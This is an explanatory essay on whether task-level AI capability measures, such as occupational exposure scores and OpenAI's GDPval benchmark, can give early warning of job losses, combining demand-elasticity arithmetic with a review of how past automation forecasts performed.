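# Task-level AI capability measures as early indicators of economic disruption

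## From tasks to jobs, and what a capability threshold is

Task-level measures of AI capability track which tasks in paid work AI systems can do or already do. Some are tests in which experts compare a model's output with a professional's. Others are exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A third kind is statistics on the work people use AI products for. Researchers and policymakers hope to use these measures as early warnings of economic disruption, meaning large falls in employment or pay across occupations that happen too fast for workers and institutions to adjust. The main worry is labor displacement, in which people lose jobs or aren't hired because AI does the work.

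AI models have improved a great deal, but widespread job losses have not followed so far. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, expert judges rate leading models' work at least as good as a professional's on many tasks. Yet *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no economy-wide displacement in US payroll records, although young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have lost ground. Unemployment has not risen more among the most exposed workers either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), sorts US workers into fifths by their occupations' AI exposure and finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

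The latest monthly US jobs figures are inconclusive. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). In November they cut 6,000, against an expected gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs think AI layoffs are only delayed. They expect little hiring or firing through 2027 and a larger effect from AI in the years after, Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026). They may be right, but such a forecast needs an explanation of how AI capability leads to job loss and why that might take years.

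### The chain from task to displacement

When a model can do a task, people lose jobs or miss out on them only if a firm adopts the model, reorganizes work around it, and then finds that it needs fewer people to meet demand for what it sells. The process can stall at any of these steps.

Most attempts to trace this chain start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. The department compiles it from continuing surveys of workers, with occupation experts filling some of the gaps. Version 31.0, released in August 2026, has 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation entries, along with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent each task is. Researchers can use it to assess which tasks AI could do, then combine the results for a whole occupation. But the database does not record the order in which a worker does the tasks or which tasks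 the others depend on, and both matter.

AI adoption is uneven. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of US firms use AI, while over 40% of employed people in a national household survey use it at work. SIEPR attributes most of the difference between surveys to method, since large firms adopt AI more often and a simple count of firms therefore understates how many workers it reaches. Even among adopters, use tends to be infrequent or limited to one or two business functions. In the Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses.

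Cost is one reason for the delay. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author imagine a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If that task is the only one left in a worker's job, the firm saves the whole wage. If the worker has nineteen other tasks, the firm still has to employ somebody, so the $10 million is much harder to justify, even though the model is equally capable at the task in both cases.

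*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, with a cost for each handoff. AI therefore does best on an unbroken run of steps, where nobody has to step in halfway. The model predicts that AI will carry out fewer of the steps that suit it when they are scattered through a job, and the paper's evidence supports this. In this model, the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on the share of tasks exposed, so two occupations with the same exposure score can end up with quite different amounts of automation.

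Firms may also choose to automate a task only partly. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer-vision work, finds that going from partial to full automation can cost orders of magnitude more than partial automation, because each further gain in accuracy takes more computing and data than the one before. The point at which firms stop automating moves as models get cheaper and better, so the finding is better evidence that there is a gap between doing most of a task and doing all of it than of where that gap lies today.

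Finally, a firm that needs less labor can leave vacancies unfilled instead of firing anyone. According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that AI leads more often to merged roles and avoided hiring than to dismissals. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that the effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. Skeptics of the Goldman forecast argue in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that some managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Public statements, by contrast, can overstate AI's role in layoffs. An analysis from Brookings, a US research institute, points out that it looks better for a chief executive to blame AI for layoffs than to admit having over-hired after the pandemic. The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is therefore a poor measure of displacement,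 and it also leaves out people who were never hired.

### The demand arithmetic

Suppose AI halves the labor that goes into each unit of a product. Whether the industry then employs fewer people depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

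Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, relates employment to productivity. Output is the number of workers times their productivity, q = A·L. In a competitive market, the price equals the wage divided by productivity, p = w/A. Employment is therefore the quantity demanded at that price divided by productivity, L = D(p)/A. If wages stay constant, a rise in productivity adds jobs when the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1.

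If demand has a constant price elasticity e, and halving the labor per unit also halves the price, customers buy 0.5^(−e) times as much as before. Each unit needs half the labor, so employment becomes 0.5^(1−e) times its old level. When e = 0.5, employment falls by about 29%. When e = 1 it stays the same, and when e = 2 it doubles.

These outcomes have all occurred, sometimes within one industry. Bessen's rough estimate of the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States is 2.13 in 1810, when most people had far less cloth than they wanted, and 0.02 in 1995, when they had about enough. At those elasticities, the same halving of labor would have more than doubled cotton employment in 1810 and cut it almost in half in 1995. The estimate for steel fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and the estimate for cars fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Employment in all three industries rose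 for decades while productivity grew rapidly, and then employment fell. Broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 American production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for part of the decline.

Halving is also a bigger change than most workplaces have undergone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity gains on particular tasks usually range from 20 to 60% in controlled studies and from 15 to 30% in most experiments at real workplaces. If a gain of 15 to 30% applied to a whole job, and e were 0.5, employment would fall by about 7 to 12%. If the gain applied to only a few of the job's tasks, employment would fall by less.

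The formula relies on two assumptions that may fail. The first is that price falls in proportion to labor cost. If wages make up only 60% of the price and other costs don't change, halving the labor cuts the price by only 30%, and the elasticity needed to keep employment steady is about 1.9 instead of 1. The required elasticity is even higher if the firm pays fees for the AI or has enough market power to keep the savings as profit.

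The other assumption is that AI makes workers more productive rather than taking whole jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI "workers" fill whole jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule predicts employment growth, simulated unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost human jobs than layoffs do. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and is indistinguishable from zero at 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every version, so its share of the work doesn't indicate how many people lose their jobs. This is only a simulation, but it shows that an elasticity a little above 1 doesn't protect human employment once AI can hold a job by itself.

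### The bottleneck arithmetic

AI can make a worker much more productive by doing most of a job, but the firm no longer needs the worker once AI can do all of it. Suppose AI takes over 80% of a job's hours at negligible cost. The worker can then spend the whole day on the remaining 20% and produce up to five times as much as before (1 divided by 0.2). That limit rises to ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, but the firm still needs the worker to finish anything.

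At 80%, the firm still needs somebody, but not everyone may keep their job, because the number of people it needs depends on demand. The two calculations therefore have to be combined. The table gives employment as a multiple of its old level, assuming price falls in proportion to labor cost.

| Price elasticity of demand (e) | AI halves the labor per unit | AI does 80% of the hours |
|---|---|---|
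| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

A job that is 80% automated could thus lose more than half its workforce or grow fivefold. Fivefold growth is an upper limit that few real markets would approach, because demand becomes less elastic as people get what they want and checking the AI's work takes time.

Economists have two families of models for what happens below 100%. The first, "O-ring" models, are named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for production in which one bad step ruins the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, and a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others. Suppose a job has five equal tasks, and the quality of each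 is proportional to the hours the worker spends on it. If AI takes over four of them and does each as well as the worker did, the worker can spend the whole day on the fifth. The quality of that task rises fivefold, and so does the value of the output. Output stays at or above its original level as long as the AI reaches about 67% of the worker's old standard on each of its four tasks. At 50%, output falls by more than two-thirds.

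In "weak link" models, the scarcest task limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so total output cannot exceed the output of any one task, even if the output of every other task is infinite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly although a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Both papers are more about economic growth than employment, but their reasoning implies that human work keeps its value as long as it is scarce.

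*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task made up of two complementary sub-tasks. While machines can do only one of them, better machines make people's work more valuable, and the share of income going to workers rises. Once machines can also do the other, however small it is, further improvement makes people's work less valuable and workers' share of income falls toward zero.

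Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices which add up tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. They also find that firms may automate tasks in bundles, even when the AI improves smoothly. An occupation's capability score could therefore climb for years while employment holds steady or grows, and employment could then drop with little further change in the score. This makes steady employment at a score of 80% weak evidence about what happens at 100%.

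The number of tasks in a job matters as well. Imas's essay contrasts a management consultant, who has at least seven or eight distinct tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. The consultant scores far higher on exposure to AI, but the driver's job may be at greater risk because automating driving alone would eliminate it.

Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service or because a new technology made it obsolete. He expected AI to continue automating jobs only in part for another ten or twenty years. This history is less reassuring now, because Bessen was writing in 2019 about systems that failed badly at most of what people do at work. He also warned that growing demand cannot preserve jobs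 in an occupation that AI replaces completely.

### Four tests of an early indicator

A measure is an early indicator of displacement if it passes four tests: it is published before the outcome, it predicts which jobs AI will affect, it predicts by how much or when, and its predictions are more accurate than a simple baseline's.

1. Somebody published it before the outcome. A score that researchers build in 2026 and compare with job losses from 2024 may explain those losses, but it warned nobody. Ratings also age. One that describes the models of a particular year may be out of date by the time employers act.
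2. It ranks occupations correctly. Those it marks as most at risk should go on to lose more jobs or pay than those it marks as safe. Existing measures can't all pass, because they disagree. Brookings notes that several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI and low on current use of it.
3. It gives a size or a date. A government deciding whether to expand unemployment insurance needs to know if it faces a 2% fall in employment or a 20% one, and whether it has one year or ten. An exposure score can't supply this alone, since 80% automation is compatible with anything from collapse to a hiring boom.
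4. It beats simple baselines. Occupations that have been shrinking tend to go on shrinking, and workers' education says something about their prospects with no reference to AI. Brookings lists other traits that could travel with exposure, among them pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work and reliance on immigrant workers. A score that ranks occupations well only because it picks out graduates at desks adds nothing to a table of education levels.

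Passing the ranking test while failing the baseline test is probably the easiest way for a measure to look better than it is.

Labor market data can also serve as a warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks payroll records by occupation and experience, suggests that particular segments of the labor market can be a leading indicator for the broader economy. Workers in those segments are already being harmed when the data shows it, but other workers might get an early warning, provided that what happens to junior programmers, for example, predicts what happens to senior ones.

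### What a capability threshold is

The developers of the most capable AI models already use measures of ability as triggers for action, though for dangers other than economic disruption. Many publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must take a stated action. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A developer with this threshold would fix the level in advance, test new models against it, and hold back any model that reached it until adequate safeguards were ready. Developers could instead set limits on the computing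 power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor measure of danger, or on the probability and scale of harm, which matter most but are very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds are the usual compromise. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that they may miss how people use a system after release. That weakness is tolerable for pathogens, where a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It matters more for mass job loss, which would take separate decisions by many thousands of employers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely, has no threshold for mass job loss.

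## Occupational exposure scores and their record as forecasts

Anyone looking for warning of job losses from AI would probably start with exposure scores, because they cover nearly every occupation in the United States. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the dominant set in *GPTs are GPTs*, around the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research group Cohere Labs, find that policy work on AI and jobs still relies on the 2023 scores, although researchers have since built newer ones.

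### How the 2023 scores work

Raters label each O*NET task according to whether access to a large language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, at equal quality. Quality is equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Under the rubric, the worker has average skill, a laptop and a text-only model. The model can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the worker supplies it.

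- "No exposure" means that the model doesn't halve the time, or that it makes the work worse. Cleaning and repairing factory equipment is an example.
- "Direct exposure" means that a chatbot alone halves the time, as it might for translating a text or summarizing a document of medium length.
- "Exposure through software" means that a chatbot alone wouldn't halve the time, but that the rater can easily imagine software built on top of it that would. The rubric puts an allergist's prescribing here, since a model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription but the doctor would still have to decide. The analysis also puts tasks that need image tools in this group.

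Both people and GPT-4 did the rating. The authors labeled a large sample themselves, and contractors who had reviewed output from OpenAI's models labeled most of the rest. The contractors knew language models well but not necessarily the work they were rating, and mostly didn't know which occupation an activity came from. An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks under a slightly reworded rubric. People and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time and agreed more closely on averages for whole occupations.

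To turn labels into a score, Eloundou and colleagues count a directly exposed task as 1, an unexposed task as 0 and a task exposed through software not yet built as one half, because somebody would still have to invest in the software. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with O*NET's "core" tasks weighted twice as heavily as its "supplemental" ones. For example, an occupation with ten core tasks, two directly exposed and four exposed through software, scores 40%. It would score 20% if the tasks exposed through software counted as 0, and 60% if they counted as 1.

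The headline results use the half credit. About 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how much credit software gets. By the human ratings, about 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed if only direct exposure counts, and up to 49% have at least half exposed if software gets full credit. Most of the exposure in the 2023 scores therefore depended on software that nobody had yet built.

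By the human ratings, survey researchers, writers, and interpreters and translators have some of the highest scores, all above 80%. Dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers are among the 34 occupations with no exposed tasks. Barbers score surprisingly high because the average does not weight tasks by their importance to the job.

If half of an occupation's hours go to directly exposed tasks and AI cuts those hours in half, the labor needed for each unit of output falls by a quarter, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI can do half the job. If price falls in proportion, employment drops by about 13% when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays level when it is 1, and rises by a third when it is 2. The rubric also gives the same label to a task that AI merely speeds up and a task that AI can finish alone. It can't separate occupations that still need a person from those that don't,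 a difference that matters most once automation nears 100%.

### Earlier forecasts and how they turned out

People were scoring occupations for technological risk long before ChatGPT. The best-known attempt is by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who circulated their estimates in 2013 and formally published them in 2017. They judged which of a sample of occupations were fully automatable, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70%. They expected three kinds of work to resist automation: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and persuading people.

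Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared these probabilities with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and by 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. Some of the high-risk predictions look very good. Employment of telemarketers, with a probability of 0.99, fell by 51%, and employment of switchboard operators, at 0.96, fell by 47%. But the high-risk group also included the occupation with the largest gain, fashion and other models, where employment rose by 131% despite a probability of 0.98.

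The averages give every occupation equal weight, so a single occupation can shift them. When the occupation "models" is excluded, the high-risk average is also about −6%, and the difference between high and moderate risk disappears. The probabilities did separate the safest occupations from the rest, but they were little help in predicting which of the others would shrink most. Even that separation comes from an unusual sample of 70 occupations, taken from the top and bottom of a separate ranking by AI use, over a period that includes the pandemic.

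Frey and Osborne's view of what would be hard for computers has proved less accurate. They gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation and editors 5.5%. Ten years after Frey and Osborne's first draft, Eloundou and colleagues ranked writers among the most exposed workers in the economy. The two scores partly contradict each other, and employment in these occupations had given little support to either by 2024. It was 4% higher than in 2019 for writers and 1% lower for editors.

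In a similar scare over offshoring in the 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI developer Anthropic, note in a 2026 paper that a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. They also note that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year occupational projections have generally got the direction right but have added little to a straight-line extension of past trends. Few of the studies below check whether an exposure score forecasts better than such an extension.

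### Tests against unemployment and employment

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) is the largest test so far. It used monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020 to calculate the probability that a worker in a given occupation, state and month was receiving benefits. It then measured how much of the variation in that probability each published score explained.

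No single score explained much of the variation. The best, Melanie Arntz and colleagues' revision of Frey and Osborne's method, explained 10.7%, and Frey and Osborne's own score explained 0.1%. The scores also differ on which occupations are exposed. On average, one score explains about 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs are negatively correlated.

An ensemble of twelve scores, each with its own statistical weight, explained 29.8% of the variation, much more than single scores did. Frank and colleagues also built a baseline from workers' education, the skills each occupation requires, the state, the year and the month. It explained 57.4%, and adding the twelve scores raised that to 75.5%, which is the best evidence that exposure scores contain information that education levels do not.

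The study is weaker evidence that exposure scores can warn of job losses from today's AI. Its data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and Eloundou and colleagues published their language-model score in 2023, so the study fits that score to outcomes that had already happened. In the full model, a measure of exposure to robots has the largest weight, followed by computer use. The language-model score has a small negative weight, so occupations more exposed to language models had slightly less unemployment, other things equal.

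The claims data also sort workers into broad occupational groups, and the standard classification has only about two dozen of these. Twelve adjustable weights can fit the differences among so few groups fairly well even if the scores measure nothing real. Frank and colleagues tested the model on observations they had held back, and it still performed well. But the same broad occupations recur in every state and month, so this test doesn't show that the ensemble would work for a new occupation or a later decade.

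Broady and colleagues studied a period that includes generative AI. Besides Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they used "AI applicability" scores that Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. An occupation scores high if people successfully use Copilot for a broad share of its work. Employment in the 38 high-scoring occupations they could match grew 4.05%, from just under 8.3 million in 2019 to 8.62 million in 2024. Employment in the 35 low-scoring occupations fell by about 1.3%. Wages rose by more than a fifth in both groups.

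Over the five years, employment growth was stronger in the high-scoring occupations than in the low-scoring ones. That counts against the simple view that exposed jobs disappear first, but most of the period came before many employers had used a chatbot. Between 2023 and 2024, however, employment fell slightly in the high-scoring occupations and grew by 2.4% in the low-scoring ones. One year is too short to establish a change in trend, and the comparison could not have been a forecast because the scores were built from 2024 conversations.

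*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) gives each occupation five scores instead of one, because AI capability keeps changing. The scores correspond to successive stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, early language models, models that handle images, models that reason step by step, and autonomous agents. Dominski and Lee described each stage to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at that stage. By GPT-4o's estimates, the average occupation's score rises from 25% at the first stage to 48% at the third and 81% at the fifth. Claude's estimates are a few points higher throughout, but the two models rank occupations similarly.

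They then compared 513 occupations in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2024–25. In occupations whose exposure had risen more between the first and third stages, employment fell more, unemployment rose more and people worked shorter hours. Lund and colleagues report that for every 10 points of added exposure, employment fell by roughly 5.6 to 8.5% and weekly hours in the main job fell by 0.31.

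If that result held up, scores of this kind would be much more useful than their record so far suggests. But the survey isn't designed to represent single occupations, and the measured changes are very noisy. The average occupation lost about 3% of its employment over the two years, but the standard deviation across occupations was nearly ten times as large. Dominski and Lee acknowledge that their method may understate the statistical uncertainty. SIEPR's unemployment figures are also evidence against the result, since they show no extra rise among the most exposed workers. And because the estimate compares occupations with each other, multiplying it by the expected rise in AI capability wouldn't give a national total. Even if the estimate is right, it only ranks occupations and gives the relative size of the effects, not their timing.

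### What happens when the rater changes

All these tests treat the exposure score as a fixed fact about an occupation. Yin, Vu and Persico tested that assumption in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by giving the 2023 rubric and identical task descriptions to three newer models, which Lund and colleagues identify as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. Improvements in AI can't explain such a gap among models of the same generation, though they could be expected to make newer models' ratings higher than GPT-4's.

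Lund and colleagues report that exposure ratings differ most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, and are stable for purely physical and purely linguistic jobs. Ratings also differ for some ordinary office jobs. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rates them much lower.

Yin and colleagues then ran the same labor market analysis with each model's scores, comparing how outcomes changed in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the estimated effect of exposure was 2.4 times as large with one set of scores as with another. For counties, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. A study could therefore find harm or no harm depending on which model rated exposure. One of the three researchers points out in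 IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that a policymaker may use such estimates to decide where to send scarce training money.

Other rubrics seem to give more consistent scores when different language models do the rating. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback), after screening out physically infeasible tasks. Three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, gave mean task scores of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100.

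The same paper's scores correlate at about 0.91 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation falls to about 0.4 when the comparison leaves out the tasks that the new models screen out as physical. Much of the agreement between the two measures is thus that AI can't do physical tasks, and a simple division of jobs into desk work and manual work would reproduce a good part of it. That agreement doesn't help a government decide whether paralegals or market researchers are in more danger.

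*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the most thorough re-estimation, pools ratings of 18,796 task-occupation pairs from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rubric keeps the 50% time saving but updates the imagined AI to an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. In the main version, each model also gets facts about the workplace and passages from recent news and research about the task. It must break the task into parts and base its label on whichever part takes most of the time. A second version weights the seven models so that their combined scores better match what people use Anthropic's Claude for.

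Most of the new models label more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did in 2023, and far fewer as exposed through software. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the software group, including those that need image tools, while the new models put only 12 to 24% there. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), gives two reasons for shifts of this kind. A standard agent can now do some tasks that once needed special software, and raters who must consider evidence and working conditions are less willing to assume a time saving in borderline cases.

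The number of workers who count as exposed then depends on the weight given to software that doesn't exist yet. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 50%.

| Credit for exposure through software | GPT-4's 2023 labels | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

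The new ratings put more workers above the line than the old ones when no credit is given, but far fewer when full credit is given. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because the choice depends on what the index is for. That may be too strong when the purpose is early warning, since one could in principle choose the credit that best predicts later job losses, though nobody seems to have done it.

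Exposure scores for individual occupations changed a lot. In the version fitted to Claude use, court reporters fell from 96% to 21% and general pediatricians from 48% to 5%, while market research analysts rose from 50% to 89% and paralegals from 53% to 86%. A retraining program that picked its occupations from the 2023 list would have to change many of them.

The new list tracks adoption of one company's product better than the 2023 labels do, but it is harder to say whether it is better overall. Mouchel and colleagues tested it against observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of the tasks that AI could speed up and that people already use it for at work. Across occupations, the fitted version correlates with that measure at 0.69, against 0.64 for the 2023 labels. A comparison limited to tasks that GPT-4 had labeled as exposed in some way is more informative. Given one such task that people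 use Claude for and one that they don't, the 2023 labels identify the one in use about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and the new ratings do so 64 to 67% of the time. Mouchel and colleagues didn't test the index against jobs or pay, and they warn against reading it as a forecast of displacement.

### Feasibility and forecasting

Eloundou and colleagues could fairly reply that most of this criticism misses what they set out to do. They estimated technical feasibility and expressly made no prediction about when firms would adopt the technology. Their definition of exposure doesn't separate work that AI helps with from work it takes over. They also warned that much of their analysis would be invalid if jobs can't be divided into tasks. Frey and Osborne had also declined to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. On this view, the fault lies with those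 who used the numbers without the caveats, which is close to what Lund and colleagues conclude.

The defense works for the authors, but it also means that the scores can't pass the third test of an early indicator, because they give neither the size nor the date of a disruption. They may still help with the more modest task of deciding which workers to watch. Eloundou and colleagues published their scores in March 2023, before most of the outcomes that researchers now study. Stanford researchers used those scores in the payroll study that found young workers losing ground in highly exposed occupations. If AI turns out to be the cause, the scores will have pointed in roughly the right direction for at least one group of workers.

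The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that nobody can know whether current estimates are correct, because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. That is too pessimistic about the older scores, which can be checked against a decade of evidence and have mostly not proved accurate. The argument is more accurate for generative AI, because Frank and colleagues' data stop before ChatGPT, and the employment comparisons by Broady and colleagues and by Dominski and Lee cover only roughly the first two years after its release.

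The scores have a basic weakness even as measures of feasibility, because raters read a one-sentence description of a task and imagine how a model would handle it. Eloundou and colleagues' raters did not have GPT-4 do the tasks and check the results. The researchers recognized that real performance might differ, especially on complex and open-ended work, and called for studies of what models can do.

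## GDPval: model work judged against professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has models do the work instead of asking raters to imagine how models would do it. A model gets a typical professional assignment and produces the report or spreadsheet. An expert in the same occupation then compares it with a professional's version. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) present the test as an early indicator, arguing that adoption rates and usage data lag behind AI's effects, while capability tests can show economic relevance before most firms have adopted AI.

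### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. It counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its work consisted of O*NET tasks that GPT-4o labeled as digital. That left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, accountants, software developers, concierges, private detectives and registered nurses, though for nurses the test covers only work that produces a file.

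Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average and sent many back for revision. By the paper's estimate, a task takes a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and kept the rest private.

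*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI, summarizes one of GDPval's public tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a quote to a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and an Excel sheet of prices, and must produce the quote as an Excel file. The quote must meet certain World Health Organization standards, which the model is expected to find on the web. The model has to combine all this into a quote the client can use, but it doesn't have to find the price list, ask the client what an ambiguous line means, or negotiate the price.

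An expert then ranks the two quotes without knowing which is the model's. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's version as good as the professional's or better. For the 2025 paper, each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

The grading is noisy, however. Two experts judging the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time but did worse on output from OpenAI's stronger models.

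The paper gives win rates by occupation, but these are a weak basis for ranking jobs by risk, which an early indicator would need to do. There are only five public tasks per occupation, so a single task can move an occupation's score by 20 points. The public tasks also involve only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks counted in the paper, or 14%. A perfect score would not show whether AI could do the other 86%, any of which might be the bottleneck that keeps a person in the job.

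### From near parity to no official score

In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. It won more than twice as often as it lost (26%), so on these tasks the experts clearly preferred its work to that of an experienced professional.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a rate of 84.9% for that model, which appears to be the last official score. The paper's results table already shows signs of saturation, the point at which a benchmark stops separating strong models from stronger ones. Five models scored between 80% and 85%, and the more powerful "Pro" versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored slightly below the standard ones.

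In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) dropped the comparison with professionals. It reports only GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models' outputs with each other. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is about 254 points above GPT-5.5's. Under the standard Elo formula, the judge should therefore prefer the newer model's work about 81% of the time. These ratings have no upper limit, but they don't show whether either model's work would satisfy an employer.

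TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that GDPval was missing from the model's September launch, an odd omission for a company that defines artificial general intelligence by performance at economically valuable work. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms this. Its long tables of results include a section on professional work but omit GDPval. Artificial Analysis still includes its own version of GDPval in the index it runs on Astra, so the tasks remain in use, but without the comparison to human professionals' work.

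Patwardhan and colleagues had expected to avoid this problem. They wrote that a win rate has no upper limit, because testers could replace the human baseline with ever stronger models. Doing so keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models, but it removes the comparison with human work, which is the most valuable part for predicting job losses. An employer deciding whether to fill a vacancy wants to know how AI compares with the applicant.

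Saturation matters here because the effect on jobs may be largest near the top of the scale, when AI goes from doing most of a job to doing all of it. A test whose graders disagree 29% of the time can't measure the difference between 95% and 100%. A government that had decided in April 2026 to act once the win-or-tie rate passed 90% would have had no official score for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Labor statistics are useful partly because statistical agencies keep publishing them after they become uninteresting or embarrassing, whereas a developer has no obligation to keep publishing its scores.

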